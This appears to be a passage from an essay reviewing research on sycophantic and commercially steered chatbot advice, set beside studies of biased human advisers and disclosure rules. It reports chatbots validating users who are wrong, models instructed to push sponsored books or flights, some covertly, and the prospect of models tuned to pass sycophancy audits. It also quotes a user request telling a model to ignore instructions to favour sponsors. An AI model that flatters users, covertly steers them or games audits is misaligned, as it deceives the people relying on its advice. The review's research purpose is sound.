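Someone who gives up a chatbot may turn to a human adviser instead of deciding alone, and human advisers can do worse than give biased advice. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders.

An earlier version of the paper, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), describes the advisers' customers. It tracks about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015 and counts six kinds of record as misconduct, including regulatory offences, criminal offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour. The median settlement was $40,000.

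About 0.6% of advisers had new misconduct on their records in an average year. The rate was 0.2 percentage points higher at firms that advised ordinary retail clients. It also varied with county population, as the table shows. These differences control for the other characteristics.

| Difference between counties | Difference in the yearly misconduct rate |
|---|---|
| 10 points more residents with a college education | −0.19 points |
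| 10 points more residents over 65 | +0.34 points |
| 10% higher household income | +0.06 points |

Misconduct was most common where people were older and less educated but had higher incomes. Income and education usually go together, so few places have high incomes and low education. Even so, counties below average on both had misconduct rates 19% higher than better-off ones.

County averages can't show which clients the advisers cheated. They also include only detected misconduct, although Egan and colleagues report that differences in detection don't explain the pattern. If less educated clients complain less often, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

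This evidence shows where bad advisers work, not who discounts their advice, and a client can't correct for an unauthorised trade by discounting a recommendation. It still matters for the comparison with AI, because a retired person with little education and some savings is among those who would lose most from a biased chatbot, but may also have some of the worst alternatives. Whether the chatbot leaves such a person worse off depends on which adviser it replaces.

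### Who asks AI for advice

Many young people take personal advice from AI. Cheng and colleagues cite two surveys from 2025. In one, nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person for serious conversations. In the other, nearly half of adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. The second survey's title, *Singles in America*, suggests that it covered only single people.

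A teenager may know chatbots well and still know little about relationships. Such a person has a large σu², and so stands to gain the most from good advice and lose the most from biased advice. But a chatbot's advice about a relationship is often less reliable than its advice about a bicycle, because it has only the user's account of the relationship.

Suppose the chatbot's opinion of a quarrel, before any tilt, is as unreliable as the novice's own, with both variances at 4. If she relies on it as heavily as she relied on the appraiser, and the tilt is again 1.5, her squared error is 4.16, compared with 4 if she had asked nobody. If she recognised how unreliable its opinion was and gave it a weight of a half, her squared error would be 2.56, even without correcting for the tilt. In this case, knowing how unreliable the adviser is matters more than knowing which way it is tilted.

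People may also choose sensibly when to ask AI for advice. In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, participants said before each decision whether they would rather talk to the AI about that task or save the conversation for a later one. They were more likely to want the AI for tasks that were complex or had a right answer, and less likely to want it for tasks that involved morality or predicting other people. Decisions converged at least as much on tasks where participants wanted the AI as on tasks where they didn't.

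If people choose this way in daily life, they mostly consult chatbots where the advice is most informative. But participants only chose between tasks. A person can prefer to ask a chatbot about taxes and still ask it about a quarrel, and the surveys suggest that many young people do.

### Whether competition reduces the tilt

If everyone understood how an adviser was biased, the adviser would gain little from the bias. Customers would correct for it, and the conflict of interest would only make the advice less credible. Kartik and colleagues point out that an investment bank in that position would want to separate its analysts from its underwriters even if no law required it. If some customers are naive, the bank can profit from misleading them and has less reason to separate the two.

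In the simplest version of the model, the adviser sends everyone the same message and wants the average listener to overestimate by an amount b. Sophisticated listeners subtract the inflation, so the naive ones must overestimate by enough to bring the average to b. If α is the share of listeners who are naive, the adviser inflates each message by b ÷ α.

*Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) derives the same formula for a single listener who may or may not be naive, then adds an upper limit to the scale. The more the adviser inflates, the more bicycles are given the highest possible value. In the table's example, b is $5 and the appraiser's form stops at $100.

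| Share of buyers who are naive | Added to each estimate | Average overestimate across all buyers, with no upper limit | Bicycles that buyers can tell apart with the $100 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 | $5 | Up to $95 at most |
| 50% | $10 | $5 | Up to $90 at most |
| 10% | $50 | $5 | Up to $50 at most |

In this model, teaching some buyers to discount the advice protects them but makes the rest worse off, because the total overestimate stays the same and fewer buyers bear it. When the scale is limited, the buyers who learned to discount also lose information. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that educating naive listeners can backfire, while measures that reduce the adviser's bias do not.

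The model assumes that naive buyers believe any figure, but most people would become suspicious well before the appraiser added $50 to the valuation of a cheap bicycle. It also has only one adviser, who aims for a particular average response. This could describe a sponsor that wants a certain volume of sales, but it describes sycophancy poorly, because sycophancy pushes different users in different directions.

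Adding advisers doesn't necessarily help. Malmendier and Shanthikumar report in their 2004 working paper that affiliated analysts' ratings were more inflated for stocks that more analysts covered. This is only a correlation, and banks may most want underwriting business from the same companies that attract many analysts. Some results from De Franco and colleagues point the other way. Institutional ownership fell by 8.2 points in the cases with fewer analysts, compared with 4.8 points overall, perhaps because a misleading rating has more influence when there are few other opinions. But in those cases, individuals and institutions didn't differ significantly in their buying and selling, so the effect of competition remains unsettled.

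Competition could also protect only some customers. Financial advisers' misconduct records are public, and about half of advisers who commit misconduct lose their jobs. Yet 44% of those advisers find another job in the industry within a year, usually at firms where misconduct is more common. Egan and colleagues suggest that the market divides, with some firms competing for customers who check advisers' records and others serving customers who don't know the records exist. If the chatbot market divided in the same way, careful users could find a less sycophantic chatbot without putting any pressure on the companies that serve everyone else.

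Users would also have to want less sycophancy, and the results of two studies seem to conflict on whether they do. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones and said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann found that adding sycophancy made their chatbot slightly less popular. Participants rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. About 65% of participants overall wanted the same chatbot again, and this share was 1.5 percentage points lower with added sycophancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

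The two results are compatible because the alternative was a disapproving chatbot in the first case and an ordinary one, which was already sycophantic, in the second. People may like about as much agreement as they now get and dislike much more or much less. That would fit the trust ratings in Naveed and Fain's experiment, which fell when the chatbot put accuracy first but didn't rise when it became more sycophantic. The subject may also matter, since people probably want support more in a quarrel than in a decision about savings. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot also gave fewer facts, so participants may have disliked that rather than the extra agreement.

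Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy, and Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that they aren't increasing it. Both can be right, since companies may have already settled near the level users prefer by 2024, which would explain the lack of any clear trend since then.

Companies do have a reason to improve chatbots in other ways. Participants preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by a wider margin than they preferred the ordinary chatbot to the more sycophantic one. But if a chatbot becomes more accurate and keeps the same tilt, users have good reason to rely on it more, and so they absorb more of the tilt. Suppose the appraiser's honest estimates improve until they are typically off by only $5, but the uncorrected tilt stays at $15. The novice's squared error barely falls, from 2.24 to 2.23. The expert now gives the advice a weight of one half,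 and his squared error rises from 0.29 to 0.69, nearly three times what it would be if he had never asked.

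## What disclosure can and cannot do

If competition doesn't remove the bias from AI advice, companies and regulators can tell users about it. But users who notice the bias because of a label may still be unable to judge its size, and even those who know its size may not act on it. Research on human advisers has also found that disclosure can make their advice worse.

### When human advisers disclose a conflict

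Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had 147 students, split into advisers and estimators, estimate the value of six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away before guessing. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. When advisers gained from high guesses, some estimators saw a note in large bold type disclosing this, and others saw no note.

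A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand to make it hard to miss. The table gives the averages. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and the houses sold for about $190,400.

| | Coins: advice | Coins: estimate | Houses: advice | Houses: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
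| Adviser gained from accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 | $204,331 | $202,529 |
| Adviser gained from high guesses, no disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 | $236,138 | $221,209 |
| Adviser gained from high guesses, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 | $255,394 | $229,605 |

Disclosure raised the values advisers suggested by $4 a jar and about $19,000 a house. Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons. Advisers may feel that exaggerating is fair once the listener has been warned, and they may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount their advice.

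With disclosure, estimators took about $26,000 off the suggested house price instead of about $15,000, but the extra $11,000 offset little more than half of the extra bias. Their final estimates were about $8,000 higher with disclosure, a difference that could be due to chance. They also earned over a third less per house, which was a clearer effect.

The coin experiment is harder to interpret. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, but only because people tended to undervalue the coins and the exaggeration offset this. Individual guesses were still worse, missing by an average of $6.69 with disclosure and $5.14 without.

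A later replication of the house-price experiment again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. Disclosure had little or no effect on how much listeners discounted the advice, but in the combined data from both experiments, listeners earned less with disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars, but their advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

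Disclosure has helped in some experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss one in which listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation, and another in which listeners could punish bad advice. They object that both experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many suggested a figure outside it. Real advisers often believe their own biased advice, and their clients rarely learn the right answer.

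Cain is defending his own earlier results here, but the objection is good and applies to many uses of chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may never find out who was right. The objection applies less to a sponsored flight, because the user can look up other fares.

Cain expects disclosure to help people who already know how much to discount advice, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers, but not ordinary investors, patients or home buyers. This would fit the pattern from finance, but it is only a prediction, because neither experiment compared experienced listeners with inexperienced ones.

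Some of the harm from disclosure probably doesn't carry over to chatbots. After a human adviser discloses a conflict, people can feel pressure to follow the advice to avoid seeming distrustful. Cain and Banker note that this pressure falls when people can ignore the advice unobserved, as chatbot users usually can. Warning users also doesn't automatically make a chatbot's persuasion more aggressive. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that a shopping chatbot used nearly the same tactics with and without "Sponsored" labels, except that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

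### Helping users notice

The simplest disclosure is a statement that the user is talking to an AI. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and the EU's AI Act both require this in some circumstances. The disclosure can help someone who thinks they are talking to a person, but it doesn't indicate which way the advice is biased.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested this kind of label and two stronger ones. They cite SB 243 and S9051, a New York bill on AI companions for minors, as evidence that lawmakers are interested in warnings. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Participants saw either no label or one of three banners above the chat.

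| Label | Wording |
|---|---|
| Basic | "This chatbot is AI, not human." |
| Sycophancy | Identified the chatbot as AI and added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." |
| Sycophancy and harm | The sycophancy label, plus a sentence saying that this has been shown to harm relationships and well-being |

The basic label had no measurable effect. The other two made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective, so at least some participants took in the warning.

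Salvi and colleagues tested labels for commercial steering. They had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books each person saw were "sponsored", and some of the chatbots had instructions to persuade people to choose these books. In one version, participants also got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those products.

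| | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any steering | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| The persuading chatbot, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
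| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The last column shows the average share of the books each participant named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no steering received a score of zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Among those who noticed the unlabelled chatbot's persuasion, accuracy was 80%.

Labels and a warning nearly doubled the share of people who noticed steering, but 60% still reported no steering. Some of them probably saw the labels but didn't treat them as evidence of bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may take "Sponsored" as a fact about the book without applying it to what the chatbot says. The result is still discouraging because these participants should have been fairly good at noticing steering. About 61% had at least a bachelor's degree, and three quarters used AI assistants at least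 a few times a week.

### Telling users how large the tilt is

Users cannot tell from any of these labels how much to adjust. The disclosures in the coin and house experiments gave the direction of the bias but not its size, and the bias grew once advisers had to disclose.

American regulators came closer to giving investors a usable number in 2002 and 2003 by requiring brokerages to publish their mix of stock ratings. Cain notes that regulators also stopped stock analysts from talking to newspapers that didn't disclose the analysts' conflicts of interest.

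Knowing the mix of ratings lets an investor reinterpret the scale. In Malmendier and Shanthikumar's figures for 1993 to 2002, a "hold" fell in the bottom two fifths of all ratings, and the typical "hold" ranked above only about 23% of them. An investor can work this out without knowing anything about underwriting or analysts' motives, but the mix doesn't show how much of the imbalance is bias.

It is unclear whether these rules taught small investors to discount ratings. Small traders began selling after "hold" ratings in 2002, but the analyst scandals broke around the same time and could also explain the change. The later study by McLean and colleagues doesn't settle the question because it looked at changes in ratings, not their level.

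A chatbot's sycophancy could also have a published number. In the two-sided test by Klem and Peters, for example, DeepSeek's model sided with whoever was asking in 82% of cases through the API and 43% on the consumer website. Suppose the model backs the person who is in the right in all the remaining cases. It then always backs a user who is right, and backs a user who is wrong with probability q, which is 0.82 or 0.43. A user who thought before asking that they were right with probability p should, if the model backs them, revise this to

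p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q)

A user who starts out 50% confident should move to 55% after the API version's approval and to 70% after the website's. A label saying that the chatbot "may agree with you" would be true of both versions, even though the API version's approval is nearly worthless and the website's is fairly informative.

Few users would do this calculation themselves, so a company would have to show them the result, for example "this chatbot also takes the other person's side in 82 out of 100 disputes when they ask". But an average over many disputes may not fit a particular one, and the company would have to update the figure whenever the model changed.

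### Changing the decision

To correct for a bias they have noticed, people must still change their decisions. The table gives the change, in standard deviations, for each of the two stronger labels compared with no label in the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Sycophancy label | Sycophancy and harm label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's ethics and sincerity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
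| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The labels may have reduced the AI's influence a little, but there is no good evidence that they did. The researchers conclude that the labels changed people's perceptions of the AI without reducing its influence, but the results are less clear-cut. The estimated effects on people's belief that they were in the right are almost as large as those on how objective the chatbot seemed, and both are in the direction the researchers hoped for. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be big enough to matter. Of the four estimates in the last two rows, only the one for the longer label's effect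 on willingness to make amends rules out an improvement of that size.

The experiment also had no group that talked to an unbiased chatbot, so the harm that the labels could have removed is unknown. Even a perfect response to a label only removes the effect of the chatbot's agreement. The student in the earlier example is 80% sure of an idea and thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot agrees with everything, so she should become about 89% sure when it agrees. If a label then convinces her that it does agree with everything, she should go back to 80%. Someone who was wrongly sure they were in the right before the conversation will still be sure after completely discounting the chatbot's support. To change their mind, they would need the criticism that the chatbot left out.

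Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest other reasons why the labels did so little. The labels didn't change how much people felt understood and cared for, and sycophancy may work more through those feelings than through people's judgement of the chatbot. People may also accept that a warning is true in general but doubt that it applies to them. The researchers also cite Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), in which warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophancy causes in political discussions.

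Labels for sponsored products did little better. In the bookshop experiment, they cut sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The persuasive chatbot had raised sponsored choices by about 34 percentage points over one that described all the books neutrally, and the labels removed about a sixth of that increase. The true effect could be anywhere from removing two fifths of the increase to slightly adding to it. Salvi and colleagues also recruited the people who saw labels about two weeks after those who saw none, so small differences between the samples could have affected the comparison.

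The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so sponsored books were no better than the others on average. People who fully corrected for the persuasion would therefore have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Even with labels, participants picked one nearly three times as often.

One reason may be that the labels were on the sponsored books, while the bias was partly in how the chatbot described the others. In conversations where people chose a sponsored book, the chatbot tended to add caveats to the other books or describe them in a few flat words. This predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored books did, although nearly every sponsored book got praise, which makes its effect hard to measure. Descriptions of sponsored books were also about 65 words longer. A reader who sees "Sponsored" can take the praise less seriously, but still doesn't know what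 the chatbot could have said about the alternatives.

People who chose a sponsored book didn't necessarily lose much. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those who had talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed the full purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, whether or not people had seen labels. If the labels had already made the sponsorship clear, the explanation should have had less effect on the people who saw them.

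Naming the direction of a bias doesn't guarantee that people will correct for it either. In an experiment Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Their answers still followed the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference, though the groups were small.

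A warning about the direction of an AI's bias did change people's minds in a larger experiment. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view, with instructions to stay truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

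Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale without a warning and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, after the strongest warning. A more general warning, which said that AI can be biased and that companies try to correct this, had significantly less effect than the warnings about the opposing party, perhaps because it was partly reassuring.

The warnings seem to make people distrust ChatGPT in general rather than adjust for the direction of its bias. Suppose a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans towards the Democrats, and ChatGPT then argues against rent control. Democrats are more likely to support rent control, so the argument runs against the supposed bias and deserves extra weight. But the warnings still reduced persuasion when DiGiuseppe and Robison accounted for whether the participant's mistaken belief fitted their party. People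 who had read the strongest warning also argued with ChatGPT more. Since ChatGPT's arguments were meant to be truthful, the warning mostly led people to keep a mistaken belief.

The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on how much participants said they knew about the topic. So this experiment gives no reason to think that knowing the subject helps people make better use of a warning.

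### Designs that ask less of the user

Other designs give users the number they lack or remove the need for it. The table shows who would probably benefit from each, but these assessments are rough because researchers have tested few of the designs on people taking advice from AI.

| Design | What the user still has to do | Who it would probably help |
|---|---|---|
| General warning label | Judge the size of the tilt and adjust for it | Few people |
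| Size and direction of the tilt, shown with the answer | Adjust for it | Naive users who are comfortable with numbers |
| The answer that a user with the opposite leaning would get | Compare the answers | Naive and alert users, but only against sycophancy |
| Published audit scores | Find the score and apply it | Alert users, and everyone if companies respond by reducing the tilt |
| Neutral comparison table | Know to ask for it | Alert users, or everyone if the table appears automatically |
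| Less tilt | Nothing | Naive users most |

Research on human advisers gives some support for showing people two answers. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. A chatbot company can't easily supply unbiased advice, but it could show what the chatbot would have told someone with the opposite leaning. The user could then average the two answers, and half the difference between them would show how far each was tilted.

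Showing people two answers would help those who had never suspected any bias, which is its main advantage over a table of audit results. It wouldn't reveal a bias that affected both answers in the same way. Some people might also pick the answer they liked, as participants in the interviews by Shi and colleagues sometimes did even after recognising the manipulation. If the advice were about a quarrel, both answers would still depend on one person's account of what happened.

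Audit scores may change companies' behaviour more than they change users' decisions. Medical Xpress (2014) reported on experiments in which human advisers could choose whether to take on a conflict of interest, and disclosure encouraged them to avoid it. In an experiment with 248 people where disclosure was voluntary, advisers also avoided the conflict and then told clients that they had none. A chatbot company can similarly choose how much sycophancy to train out, so it would have a reason to compete for a good score if enough customers or journalists paid attention. Naive users would then benefit without reading the scores. But a company could tune its model to do well on the test, and a score measured through the API could mislead people who use the website.

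Users can also limit the bias by changing what they ask for. Maier and colleagues added one of four short requests to a traveller's message and measured how often models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request added to the message | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
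| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

GPT-4o's rate fell from 45% to 26% when the website's operator instructed it to serve the customer, and to zero when the user asked for a table.

A table might also counter the neglect of unsponsored products that Salvi and colleagues observed, because it gives every option the same columns. But people choosing a book have no equivalent of the lowest fare to go by, and the model would still select what appears under headings such as "style" or "reader reactions".

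Maier and colleagues tested only models, on a single kind of decision, so it remains unknown how many people would use such a request or make better choices with it. They call AI literacy the strongest remedy they measured, but they measured only the effect of the wording once someone had typed it, and a naive user has no reason to type it. Shopping assistants could produce the table by default, which would protect people who have never heard of the problem, but a company that earns commission has little reason to do this unless a regulator requires it. Maier and colleagues also accept that comparison tools won't protect someone in financial distress whom a chatbot has just referred to a payday lender.

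Users can try to reduce sycophancy by not revealing which answer they want. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is. As its title suggests, asking a question is safer than stating an opinion. This approach also requires some awareness of the problem, and it helps little when the chatbot has stored the user's views from earlier conversations.

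Reducing the bias itself requires nothing from users. It can have side effects: Pulipaka and colleagues found that a system prompt that cut sycophancy also made models respond worse to people's feelings. It would also help naive users but hurt anyone who had learned to discount the advice. If an appraiser's bias falls from $10 to $4, a buyer who takes the figures literally now overpays by $4 instead of $10, while a buyer who keeps subtracting $10 values the item $6 too low. A company that makes its chatbot less sycophantic should therefore say so, and by how much, because its most careful users may otherwise keep correcting for the old, larger bias.
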